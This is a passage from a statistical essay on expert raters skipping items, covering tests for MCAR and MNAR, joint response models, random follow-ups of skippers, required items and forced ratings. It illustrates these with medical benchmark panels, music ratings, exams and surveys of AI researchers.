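Here nₖ is the number of experts with pattern k, ȳₖ lists their average ratings on the items they rated, and μ̂ₖ lists the averages expected on those items under MCAR. The matrix Σ̂ₖ holds the variances and covariances of the ratings, so that a difference counts for more when ratings vary little. Under MCAR, d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of items rated in each pattern, summed across patterns, minus the number of items in the grid. For the forty physicians that is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and d² is 4.9. If MCAR held, a value at least that large would occur about 3% of the time, so the analyst would normally reject MCAR.

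Blanks that fail the MCAR test may still be MAR rather than MNAR. Li gives an example using fictional blood tests for 371 people, about two thirds of whom lack at least one of four results. The test rejects MCAR (p = 0.028). An extended version allows the expected averages to vary with recorded characteristics, and after adjusting for weight, age and sex, it finds no significant evidence of a difference (p = 0.32). The blanks are then consistent with MAR. In a rating panel, differences in specialty could easily cause a rejection in the same way. However, adjusting for many characteristics can make the extended test too cautious. In Li's simulations with 100 people and 20 characteristics, it raised a false alarm only 2.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

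A non-significant result doesn't establish MCAR either. Spohn, Näf and colleagues (2021), in *PKLM*, point out that such tests compare the groups only on recorded ratings of the same items, while the groups may still differ in the ratings that are missing. If the physicians who skipped the second answer had rated the first just as their colleagues did, Little's test would have found no difference, even if all of them had withheld a fail on the second.

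The test is also poorly suited to rating grids, because it is meant for many people and few variables, and panels usually have few people and many variables. The five physicians in the invented grid already have four different patterns of blanks. According to *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices* (2024), the test applies when every pair of variables has been observed together. The 105 areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues form 5,460 pairs, and if each of the 53 respondents had assessed ten areas, they would have covered at most 2,385 of those pairs.

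The test's statistical behaviour is also a concern. *A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random* (2023) reports that its false-alarm rate is far from the intended level when the data aren't normally distributed, and ratings from 1 to 5 seldom are. In simulations with 100 people, *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) found that the test lost much of its power as the number of variables grew. It also notes that a standard implementation in R accepts at most 30 variables.

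Spohn and colleagues designed their own test for sparser data. It repeatedly picks a few columns at random, keeps the rows that are complete on them, and trains a classifier to predict from those values which other cells are blank. If the classifier predicts better than it does when the patterns are shuffled, the analyst rejects MCAR. The test works even if every expert has a unique pattern of blanks, but it too cannot assess ratings that are missing for everyone with a given pattern.

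### Indirect signs of MNAR

Analysts who suspect that experts withheld particular ratings can check whether skips are related to a recorded quantity that should resemble the missing rating. Such a relationship doesn't prove that the ratings are MNAR, because they may be MAR once the model includes the recorded quantity. But it suggests MNAR, because skipping that depends on a close proxy for the rating may well depend on the rating too.

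One related measure is how harshly frequent skippers rate the items they do answer. The physicians who skipped the second answer had been tougher on the first, so they might have been tougher on the second as well. This comparison has to use the same items for everyone, since frequent skippers may have rated an easier or harder selection. It can also mislead. Suppose an expert would give five answers a 4 and five a 2, for an average of 3.0, but skips four of the 2s because she dislikes criticising people. Her remaining ratings average 3.67. Anyone comparing her with colleagues would think she was generous and might expect her missing ratings to be high.

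Survey researchers also use people who respond late or only after a reminder as a rough guide to those who never respond. If experts who respond promptly give an area an average rating of 3.6, those who need one reminder give it 3.3, and those who need two give it 3.0, researchers might infer that nonrespondents would rate it lower still. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) formalises a related idea. It uses a proxy recorded among respondents to estimate how opinion is related to responding, and assumes a joint normal distribution to extend that relationship to nonrespondents.

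I would put less weight on this sign in an expert panel than in a public survey.

A late reply often means only that the expert was busy, and busy experts may not resemble unwilling ones. O'Brien and colleagues used their late invitations to fill gaps in coverage, so comparing their late and early respondents would partly compare different fields. Reminders also apply to whole questionnaires, but an expert who replies within the hour may still skip the one item on which she has something awkward to say.

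A third comparison is between experts' skips and their colleagues' ratings of the same items. If experts tend to skip answers that their colleagues failed, they may be avoiding giving low scores. That inference would be wrong for item N1 of the invented grid, where the three physicians who skipped would have passed the answer that the other two failed. The colleagues who rate an item are also a selected group, and their scores are a poor guide to the scores the skippers would have given when the two groups judge the item differently.

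An outside judge who scores everything avoids that selection. In MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash could serve as that judge, since it never abstained. For each physician, an analyst could compare the model's pass rate on the answers she judged with its pass rate on those she declined. But the model may be least reliable on the answers she declined, and nobody can check it there because she gave no verdicts. Models can also be biased. In five of six comparisons by Philipp and colleagues, a model judging answers from another model in its own family was 4 to 12 percentage points more favourable than judges from other families.

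MedQADE also contains a measure that involves no judge. Before any physician saw the questions, the researchers recorded whether at least one of the five AI models had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word. The published counts show how often answers in each group went unlabelled.

| | Answers | Without a label | Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exact match | 3,800 | 27 (0.7%) | 92.5% |
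| No exact match | 15,200 | 347 (2.3%) | 59.2% |

Labels are missing about three times as often in the group with worse answers. This is only a weak reason to suspect that missing verdicts lean towards "incorrect", because ties between physicians also remove labels, as abstentions do, and comparing answers within each group already accounts for the difference between groups.

### Models that estimate rating and responding together

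Psychometricians, who study tests and rating scales, build the first of these signs into a statistical model. *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (Holman and Glas, 2005) proposed a procedure for assessing how far an analyst can ignore missing data, and demonstrated it on a medical disability scale. The general approach is to fit one model to the answers and another to the blanks, with the two sharing information about each person.

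For pass-or-fail verdicts, a simple version is

log odds that expert i passes item j = θᵢ − bⱼ

log odds that expert i rates item j = ξᵢ − dⱼ

ξᵢ = κθᵢ + eᵢ

In a rating panel, θᵢ is the expert's leniency, ξᵢ is her readiness to respond, and eᵢ is the part of that readiness unrelated to leniency. For each item, bⱼ is how hard it is to pass and dⱼ is how strongly it puts experts off rating it. If κ is zero, the skips carry no information about leniency and the model reduces to MAR. If κ is positive, strict experts skip more, and the model predicts lower ratings for the items a frequent skipper left blank than the ratings she gave would suggest on their own. The adjustment is small for an expert who has rated hundreds of items, because her leniency is already clear from her ratings.

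In *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, Glas, Pimentel and Lamers extend the approach to graded answers, such as scores from 1 to 5, and add background characteristics. The link between the trait and whether people respond can also differ by topic. In a test analysed in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014), ability strongly affected whether people answered a set of items mostly from the mathematics section, but only weakly affected whether they answered items in logic and verbal comprehension. A model with a single κ would have obscured that difference.

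Zhang, Chen and Kuha (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Multiple Imputation with Non-ignorable Missingness*, applied one of these models to survey answers about fairness and income from 48,577 people in 29 European countries. In the two largest national samples, Italy and Austria, they found strong evidence that κ was not zero (p < 0.001). Filling in the blanks with the model hardly changed the results for a question that 2.1% of people had left unanswered. It consistently raised the share who thought top earners' incomes were unfairly high, a question 8.4% had left unanswered. The largest changes were in the correlation between that opinion and people's own income, where 23% lacked at least one of the two answers. Using only the people who answered both questions appears to exaggerate the correlation.

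Zhang and colleagues compared their model with an analysis that dropped incomplete answers, so the changes combine the effects of allowing for MNAR and using more of the recorded data. The model also covers only one form of MNAR, in which a general tendency to respond is associated with general attitudes. It leaves out skipping driven directly by the missing answer, as when a physician rates freely but withholds one harsh verdict. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of skipping is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its size.

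In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker examined how approaches to missing data perform when skipping depends on the answer itself, on a latent tendency to skip, or on both. None of the approaches gave unbiased estimates in every case.

The small size of expert panels also makes non-random skipping hard to detect. With ten physicians, an observed correlation of 0.5 between leniency and readiness to respond has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. MedQADE has far more answers than physicians, so whether physicians tend to skip the answers they also tend to fail could be estimated much more precisely. But that estimate would rely on colleagues' ratings of the same item, which indicated the wrong direction on N1.

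### Two explanations for the same grid

The forty physicians show why better modelling can't settle the matter. Here are two explanations of their blanks.

In the first case, strict physicians skip more. A physician who passed the first answer has a 25% chance of skipping the second, and one who failed it has a 60% chance. Given her rating of the first answer, her opinion of the second doesn't affect whether she skips it, so the blanks are missing at random (MAR). Within each row of the table, the physicians who skipped the second answer would have passed it at the same rate as those who rated it.

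In the second case, physicians are reluctant to fail an answer. Every physician who would pass the second answer does so, and all the skips come from those who would have failed it, so the blanks are missing not at random (MNAR).

| | Strict physicians skip more | Physicians avoid giving a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the 17 skippers would have given | 10 pass, 7 fail | 17 fail |
| Whole panel's verdicts | 26 pass, 14 fail | 16 pass, 24 fail |
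| Majority label | Pass | Fail |

Both explanations predict exactly the recorded counts. Under the first explanation, 75% of the physicians who passed the first answer rate the second answer, and 80% of those pass it, which gives 60% passes, 15% fails and 25% skips. Under the second explanation, 60% of the same physicians would pass the second answer, and all of them record a rating. The other 40% would fail it, but only three in eight of them record a rating, which gives the same percentages. The other row works the same way. No measure of fit can therefore favour either explanation, although they imply opposite labels for the answer.

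Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that this is always possible. Any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. The reason is visible once the model's joint distribution is in two parts, with Yₒ for the surviving ratings, Yₘ for the missing ones and R for the pattern of blanks:

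P(Yₒ, Yₘ, R) = P(Yₒ, R) × P(Yₘ | Yₒ, R)

The first factor describes everything the analyst can see, and the second describes the missing ratings given what she can see. To calculate the probability of the observed data, she sums over all possible values of Yₘ, and the second factor drops out because it sums to 1. She can therefore replace it with any other distribution without changing the fit, including one that makes the blanks MAR.

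If only one item has blanks, the MAR replacement simply gives the skippers the same spread of ratings as the experts who rated the item and otherwise have the same record. Scattered blanks require more care. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) distinguishes two constructions. The one used by Molenberghs and colleagues always preserves the fit, but the result is MAR only under a further condition. An earlier construction provides a MAR version of any observed data.

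The result also covers joint models like that of Holman and Glas, so rejecting κ = 0 is evidence against MAR only for someone who accepts the rest of the model. A poor fit from one MAR model isn't evidence against MAR in general either, because a more flexible MAR model may fit perfectly.

Molenberghs and colleagues demonstrate this with a Slovenian opinion survey taken a month before the December 1990 vote on independence. The government counted abstention as a no, so the researchers estimated the share of people who would both turn out and vote yes. Many of the 2,074 respondents said "don't know" to one or both questions. Nine models with different assumptions about those answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine fit the observed counts perfectly but gave very different predictions for the people who hadn't answered. Those four models had the same missing-at-random (MAR)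 counterpart, which gave 89.2%.

In the vote itself, the share was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for assuming MAR in the main analysis. But this is one case, and answering "don't know" a month before a national vote may have little in common with a physician's refusal to grade a colleague's work.

### What testing can still rule out

Recorded ratings can contradict some versions of MAR. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) represents assumptions about missing data as a graph. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each incomplete variable is paired with another that records whether its value is missing. For example, an arrow from "field" to "skipped item A" means that an expert's field affects whether she skips A. When researchers leave out an arrow, they assume that one thing doesn't affect another, and some of those assumptions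 are testable.

They show that MAR, as they define it, is testable whenever at least two items have blanks. Suppose some experts skipped item A, some skipped item B, and the study recorded everyone's field. If field alone explains the skips, cardiologists who gave A a high score should skip B as often as cardiologists who gave A a low score. If 10% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers skip B, field does not fully explain the skips, and the missing arrow probably runs from A's rating to skipping B.

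This doesn't contradict Molenberghs and colleagues, because the two papers use different definitions. Mohan and Pearl require skipping to depend only on variables with no missing values. Rubin's MAR is weaker, and allows an expert's skip on B to depend on her rating of A as long as she gave one. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) explains that graphs can't express Rubin's version, because a graph's arrows connect variables, while his condition concerns the particular values that were recorded. The cardiologists' result therefore rules out the stricter condition, but Rubin's could still hold.

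Some MNAR models are testable too. If an expert marks each of two items as pass or fail, or skips it, there are nine possible outcomes. Their frequencies across experts must sum to 100%, so only eight can vary freely. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes MAR and MNAR graphs that have only seven parameters, so some sets of frequencies are incompatible with them.

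Bojinov, Pillai and Rubin (2017), in *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data*, offer three similar diagnostic tests that also indicate which variables are most likely responsible for a failure. When a test fails, they recommend checking how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about the missing values. For a panel, that would mean focusing on the topics where the tests fail.

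For reluctant experts, the arrow that matters most runs from a rating to the skipping of that same rating. Mohan and Pearl prove that no test on the recorded data can refute the claim that this arrow is absent. They also give two graphs that no amount of data could distinguish, although one calls for averaging within groups and the other for a plain average of the recorded values. An analyst has to choose between them using what she knows about how the experts worked.

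To test that arrow directly, she needs information about the missing ratings themselves. The regression test in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (2022), for instance, uses augmented data to include the incomplete variable as a predictor of its own missingness. For the forty physicians, a few new verdicts would be enough. She could pick five of the 17 skippers at random and ask them to rate the second answer. If strict physicians simply skip more, ten of the 17 would pass it, and the chance that all five would fail it is about 0.3%.

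## Collecting the ratings that show what skippers think

Asking five of the 17 physicians for the verdicts they withheld would be a small version of a method statisticians devised for postal surveys in the 1940s. Organisers can also plan for skips before a study begins by randomly choosing which ratings to insist on, which experts to pay and which items each expert sees.

### Following up a random sample of skips

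Interviews usually get an answer but cost much more than postal questionnaires, which many people ignore. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed combining the two, in an article later excerpted as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004). Researchers would post the questionnaire to everyone in a sample, then interview a random selection of the people who hadn't replied.

The same idea works for skipped ratings. Suppose r of a panel's N experts rate an item, with an average of ȳᵣ, and s skip it. The organisers pick m of the skippers at random and persuade all of them to rate it after all, with an average of ȳₘ. The estimate of the whole panel's mean is

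(r/N) × ȳᵣ + (s/N) × ȳₘ

The follow-up average replaces the skippers' unknown average. Because the organisers chose at random which of the skippers' ratings to collect, the resulting estimate is correct on average, whatever made the experts skip.

In the two-topic example, five of the twenty experts rated topic B, averaging 0.80, and the fifteen who skipped it would have averaged 0.50. Suppose the organisers follow up five of the skippers, and their ratings average 0.52. Weighting each group by its share of the panel gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.59, close to the true mean of 0.575. Averaging all ten ratings equally would give 0.66, which is too high because each follow-up rating represents three skippers but is counted only once.

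If the skippers' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. The bias in the original average was 0.225, so five extra ratings are enough to show that B's large lead over A came from who rated it, but not which topic is really ahead, because the true difference is only 0.015.

Official surveys work this way on a large scale. In the American Community Survey design described by NORC, a US survey organisation, the Census Bureau writes to households, telephones those that don't reply, and then visits a subsample of the rest. The Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, 2024).

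The random draw matters because staff who choose for themselves will pursue the people who are easiest to get answers from. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, mention the temptation of "quick wins", people who seem willing and resemble those who have already answered. An organiser who rings the three colleagues she knows best would be doing the same. If an expert outside the follow-up sample later volunteers a rating, an unbiased estimate has to leave it out, because the sampled skippers already represent her. Thompson and colleagues report that survey managers hate discarding such data, so in practice they keep the late replies and accept a little bias.

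Organisers also have to decide which skips to follow up. In the earlier example of twenty cardiologists and twenty neurologists, 300 of the 490 skips were cardiologists skipping nervous-system items. Following up one skip in ten everywhere would produce 30 ratings from that group and only four from cardiologists who skipped heart items. Thompson and colleagues expect equal follow-up rates to give the least sampling error overall, but they also tested plans that concentrate on the groups with the lowest response rates. A panel that mainly wants to compare topics would probably do better with the second approach.

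Some experts will also refuse the second request. If only three of the five skippers of topic B respond, the follow-up represents 60% of the skippers, and 30% of the panel's ratings remain unknown instead of 75%. The delay can also change the answer, since an expert who gets a second request may read up on the item first, though organisers can ask whether she did.

### A few items that everyone must rate

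A follow-up means going back to busy experts. Organisers can avoid this by picking some items at random at the start and requiring every expert to rate them.

Suppose each of the twenty cardiologists must rate ten of the 50 nervous-system items, for a total of 200 ratings. They skip 30% of such items when allowed to, so they would have given about 140 of these ratings anyway. The requirement adds about 60 ratings, or three per cardiologist. Removing the skip option from all 50 items would add 300.

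To learn what skippers think, the organisers also need to identify the 60 extra ratings. They can ask each expert, before she rates a required item, whether she would have skipped it if allowed. For each item, they can then separate the ratings experts would have given anyway from those they gave only because they had to.

The organisers have to choose the required items at random. If they choose the ones they consider most important or easiest to understand, the gap between willing and unwilling raters may be different on the rest of the list. Even with a random choice, ten items show the size of the gap for the topic as a whole but provide little information about any particular item among the other 40.

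MedQADE's shared core and LMCA's random set of 52 critiques came close to this design. But MedQADE's physicians could still abstain, and nobody recorded which critiques the LMCA raters would have preferred to skip.

### Paying or prompting half the experts

Organisers who can't require raters to answer every item can still encourage a randomly chosen half of the panel to skip less. They might offer that half a small payment for each item rated, or send them an extra message asking them not to leave gaps. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar opinions. Any difference between their average ratings then comes from the people whom the payment or message persuaded to answer, as long as it doesn't alter anybody's rating.

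Let f₁ and m₁ be the share who rate the item and their average in the paid half, and f₀ and m₀ the same figures in the unpaid half. If the payment persuades some experts to rate and puts nobody off, the persuaded experts' average is

(f₁m₁ − f₀m₀) / (f₁ − f₀)

Suppose 40% of the unpaid experts rate an area, with an average of 4.0, and 70% of the paid experts do, with an average of 3.7. The 30% who rate only when paid must have averaged (0.70 × 3.7 − 0.40 × 4.0) / 0.30 = 3.3, which is lower than the 4.0 from those who rate unpaid. The last 30%, who skip even when paid, may rate the area lower still, but estimating their ratings requires a further assumption of the kind used in selection models.

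This method needs many more ratings than a follow-up does. If ratings in each half have a standard deviation of one point, the estimate of 3.3 has a standard error of about 0.4 with 100 experts in each half and about 0.8 with 20. A study with a small panel should therefore randomise by item, so that each expert gets the payment on a random half of her list, and estimate one figure for a whole topic.

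The wording of requests and the terms of payment need care. A message such as "we have few ratings for this area" probably won't influence raters' opinions, but "this area is neglected" might raise their scores. Paying only for correct verdicts could discourage raters from answering, as small penalties for mistakes did in one of the film-trivia experiments, while paying for any answer could encourage careless ones.

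### Songs that listeners hadn't chosen to rate

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues at Yahoo! and the University of Toronto used random assignment to measure how far the ratings people choose to give differ from those they would otherwise have left out. Their study, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), first appeared in 2007.

Listeners to Yahoo!'s internet radio service could rate any song from 1 to 5 while it played. In 2006 the researchers asked volunteers to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with those the same people had already chosen to give to songs on the list. The main analysis covers 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs on the list.

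Scores of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among the assigned songs. To check whether the study had made people harsher, Marlin and colleagues compared the scores in about 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both times. The two scores agreed well.

They also asked people how often they rated songs they hated, loved or felt neutral about, and used a separate group of 400 listeners to estimate the actual chance that a song would get a rating. The question's five degrees of liking, from hate to love, roughly match the five rating scores.

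| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

If listeners' true opinions were spread evenly over the five scores, the average would be 3.0. Given these probabilities, the ratings listeners chose to give would average 4.4.

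The two columns differ for songs people hate. Listeners said they rated these nearly as often as songs they loved, but the estimated chance of their rating a hated song was 16 times lower. This is probably because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked, so they seldom heard songs they hated. A song that never played is like an item the organisers never offered, so the estimates in the last column reflect both true skips and songs the listener never had the opportunity to rate.

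About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Marlin and colleagues consider this and the difference in scores, taken together, compelling evidence against MAR. They acknowledge that the difference alone wouldn't disprove MAR, because a richer model of people's tastes might explain the gaps.

The random ratings also greatly improved prediction. A model that ignored why ratings were missing mispredicted scores for the assigned songs by 1.21 points on average. When the researchers gave it the chances in the table, the error fell to 0.71. Those chances came from only 400 people, with ten random ratings each, while the model was trained on about 218,000 chosen ratings. When the model had to estimate the chances, with the same figures only as a starting guide, its predictions were much less accurate, and it tended to treat almost every missing score as a 2.

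The chosen ratings were also sparse. In the larger public version of the data, 97.6% of the cells are blank, according to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), compared with about 90% in the survey of AI research priorities. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reused the data and found that prediction errors were lower for the assigned ratings than for the chosen ones, even though there were far fewer assigned ratings to learn from. However, each model was tested on the same kind of rating it had learned from, so the assigned ratings may simply have been easier to predict.

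### Students who chose a question and answered both

Exams that let students choose their questions have a similar problem, because nobody sees how a student would have done on the question she avoided. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked high-school students who had taken the Advanced Placement chemistry exam to choose between multiple-choice questions, and then made them answer all of them. (Wang (1993) puts the number of students at 213, and a later account puts it at 225.)

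That later account, *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018), describes one pair of questions in detail. Question 12 was much harder than question 11, yet 20% of the students preferred it. Those students then did far better on question 11 than on question 12. The students who preferred question 11 did better than them on both questions.

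If each student had answered only her preferred question, weaker students would have answered the hard one, question 12, and stronger students the easy one, question 11. This would have made question 12 look even harder than it was and question 11 even easier. Thissen and colleagues concluded that offering choice on a test is fair only "when it is unnecessary". To adjust scores fairly, examiners need to know how students would have done on the questions they avoided, and once the scores are adjusted, the choice no longer helps anyone.

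Students judged better in other studies. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, reviews a 1997 experiment in which students chose between two essay topics and then wrote on both. Depending on the topic, between 61% and 92% had picked the one on which they scored higher, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, people who chose their essay question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than people assigned to it. But Education Next's *More Facts, Fewer Hopes* quotes the statistician Howard Wainer on a study in which students scored lower on the topics they liked more.

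In *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, Liu and Wang repeated the choose-then-answer design with 513 students aged about 14 and seven pairs of mathematics questions. They hid the answers to the unchosen questions, fitted several models to the remaining answers, and compared the results with those from the complete data. Models that included a tendency to choose certain questions came closer to the complete-data results than models that ignored it. The tendency was positively correlated with ability, so the missing answers were not ignorable.

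### From listeners and students to experts

A panel of specialists can't sensibly be assumed to show the 16-fold difference found for songs or the 20% of students who made a poor choice. Listeners were reporting their tastes and had no reason to rate songs that bored them. The students were still learning chemistry, and a neurologist should be much better at telling which neurology items she can judge.

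The type of judgement may matter more than who makes it. Rating the importance of a research area is somewhat like rating songs, since there is no answer key and people spend time on what they like. Respondents to the AI research survey who chose their own categories never saw the rest, which was equivalent to the radio service's steering. Deciding whether a medical answer is correct is more like the chemistry exam, where the issue is whether people recognise what they don't know. A cardiologist choosing among neurology items may be in much the same position as the chemistry students.

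The best evidence from experts is still the philosophers' survey, in which people who volunteered for extra questions answered some of them differently from colleagues the organisers had randomly assigned to those questions. That supports using the design on experts, but each panel will need its own data to estimate the size and even the direction of the gap.

### Asking for reasons and confidence

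Some useful measures take only a few extra clicks. The simplest is to ask experts why they are skipping an item and give them a choice of reasons that lead to different next steps.

| Reason for the skip | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|
| Outside my field | Ask for a best guess, marked as a guess |
| The item is unclear | Rewrite it and send it again |
| I know the evidence and am undecided | Record this as a finding |
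| Conflict of interest, or I'd rather not say | Offer a confidential follow-up |
| No time | Send the item again later |

The fourth option is worth including even if few people use it. Some reluctant experts will still give a false reason, so organisers should treat the answers as clues.

Experts who do rate an item can report how they arrived at the rating. In *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, test-takers answered questions and then chose one of four descriptions: no guessing, a guess informed by partial knowledge, a guess based on cues such as the wording, or a random guess. A rating panel could use almost the same list to distinguish a neurologist's 3 for a mediocre answer from a cardiologist's 3 for an answer she didn't understand.

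A confidence score does this on a scale. As on the economists' panel in Chicago, experts can answer every item without claiming to be sure of every answer. The analyst can later leave out the low-confidence ratings, give them less weight or compare them with the others. If asking for confidence also encourages guessing, as it may have done in the film-trivia experiments, that may suit a panel that wants guesses and labels them as such.

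A record of which items people chose can be informative on its own. Thissen and Wainer (1992) argue in *Choosing* that knowing only which exam questions students picked might measure their proficiency as reliably as marking the answers. Data files should therefore list the items each expert saw and declined, including any she declined at first and rated later.

### Hiding the topic and assigning items at random

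AI Impacts, a research group, has run four large surveys of AI researchers about the future of the field. People who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about its dangers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains what the organisers did about this problem in 2023.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" sent individual invitations to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered payment and sent many reminders. 2,778 people took part, or about 15%. Most of them presumably decided to take part before they knew that some questions concerned human extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of the pages those people could see, only the third mentioned extinction.

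The survey showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the organisers ask more questions without making the survey longer. On average, 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for a question about when machines could take over the job of AI researcher.

These figures are good evidence that skipping had little effect on the answers. They are much weaker evidence about the 85% who never took part, and the FAQ is the organisers' own defence of their survey. The organisers looked up the characteristics of many non-respondents and found that women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate. They also report that respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave a median risk of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. That counts against the idea that worried researchers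 produced the headline figure, although people with little interest in the subject who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

Neurologists on a panel will always know roughly what they are about to rate, but the organisers can still ask them to agree to rate a batch of items before seeing them.

In the survey of AI research priorities, 53 respondents assessed about ten areas each. If they had chosen five and the organisers had drawn the other five at random, about 265 assessments would have been randomly assigned. That is only two or three for each of the 105 areas, but about 13 for each of the 20 categories, which would be enough for a rough comparison of what insiders and outsiders think of each category. However, fewer ratings would have come from people who knew the area well.

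### The cost of a full grid

The most direct solution is to have everyone rate everything they receive. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) did this with a small panel in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. Ten headache specialists, with an average of about 22 years' medical experience, compared summaries of the medical literature on ten questions. Each question had four summaries, one written by a specialist on the panel and three by AI models. Each specialist reviewed all four summaries for five questions, which did not include the question they had written about.

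The panel completed all 200 assessments, with no numerical ratings missing. Thirteen of the 150 text boxes for explaining scores were empty, possibly because some reviewers found no faults to explain.

The reviews took more than 120 hours, or at least 12 hours per specialist and 36 minutes per summary. The grid was still only half full, because each specialist saw five of the ten questions by design. If each specialist had reviewed every summary except those for their own question, the group would have needed 216 hours at the same pace.

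Those reviews were unusually detailed. A verdict of correct or incorrect might take a minute, but at that rate each of MedQADE's ten physicians would have needed about 317 hours to judge all 19,000 answers. For a benchmark of that size, requiring raters to complete a random subset is the only realistic way to get complete ratings.

A full grid looks much more affordable for the survey of AI research priorities. Its organisers told respondents to allow about ten minutes per category, so rating all 20 categories would have taken about 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is too much to ask of 53 volunteers, but a funder about to spend millions of dollars could pay 20 researchers for half a day each, or about 67 hours in total.

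The headache specialists were also all working within their own narrow field. Ten people from ten specialties could have filled in the same grid and given just as many ratings, but some of those ratings would have been guesses.

### Are forced ratings just noise?

People who know nothing about an item have no hidden opinion of it to reveal. If they answer at random, requiring them to rate it only replaces a missing rating with a meaningless one.

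Survey researchers have tested this by offering a "no opinion" option to some people and withholding it from others. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analysed nine such experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education and those who put little effort into their answers were the most likely to choose the option. People also chose it more often on questions late in the survey, and when they answered secretly rather than aloud. Most of these patterns suggest that some people use the option to avoid working out what they think.

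Krosnick and colleagues then checked whether withholding the "no opinion" option made the answers worse, partly by testing whether people gave the same answer when asked again later. Suppose 80% of people have a real opinion on a yes-or-no question and repeat their answer 90% of the time, while the other 20% toss a coin each time and so repeat theirs half the time. If all the coin-tossers choose "no opinion" when it is offered, the remaining answers are 90% consistent. Without the option, consistency falls to 82%. The researchers found no such loss of quality when they left the option out, and concluded that offering it may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

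That became the conventional wisdom, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, which agrees that people sometimes avoid the effort of answering but argues that the question should be re-examined. Most polling organisations now use online panels, and little is known about how a "don't know" option affects their estimates. Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, prefers to decide question by question. He would leave the option out only if nearly all respondents could be expected to have a view already, which he thinks is probably the less common case.

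His rule suits expert panels well. Most AI researchers probably have some opinion about whether testing for dangerous capabilities matters, so the organisers can reasonably press them for it, whereas most cardiologists have no view on the dose of a rare epilepsy drug. The household experiments offer little reassurance about pressing the cardiologists, because consistent answers can still be wrong, as when a cardiologist with a firm misconception gives the same wrong verdict every time.

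Purely random guessing is a manageable problem when estimating what the panel thinks. Suppose each of the five reluctant experts in the follow-up of topic B gives a rating that differs from her considered opinion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the estimate then rises from 0.04 to 0.08, still much smaller than the bias of 0.225 that the follow-up removes.

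Guesses that all lean the same way are more troublesome. People with no opinion often choose the middle of the scale, and topic B's skippers would have given it an average score of 0.50, exactly the middle. They could consider the topic mediocre or know nothing about it. Confidence scores would help to distinguish these explanations. It would also help to ask the same experts about a few similar topics that specialists agree are excellent or poor, because only experts who can't judge them will keep choosing 0.50.

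Benchmark organisers can collect reluctant ratings without counting them in the vote that sets the reference labels. If the three physicians who skipped item N1 of the invented grid had given their verdicts and marked them as guesses, the neurologists' ratings could still have decided the label, and the organisers would also have learned that everyone else had mistaken a wrong answer for a correct one.

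## Correcting the estimates and bounding what remains unknown

Once a study has stopped collecting ratings, an analyst can only replace the missing ones with assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A single corrected figure requires strong assumptions, because weak ones give only a range, which may be too wide to use.

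In the two-topic example, topic B scores 0.80 from the five experts who rated it, and topic A scores 0.60 from the 18 who rated it. If all twenty experts had rated both topics, A would have been narrowly ahead, at 0.59 to 0.575.

### Weighting by the response probability

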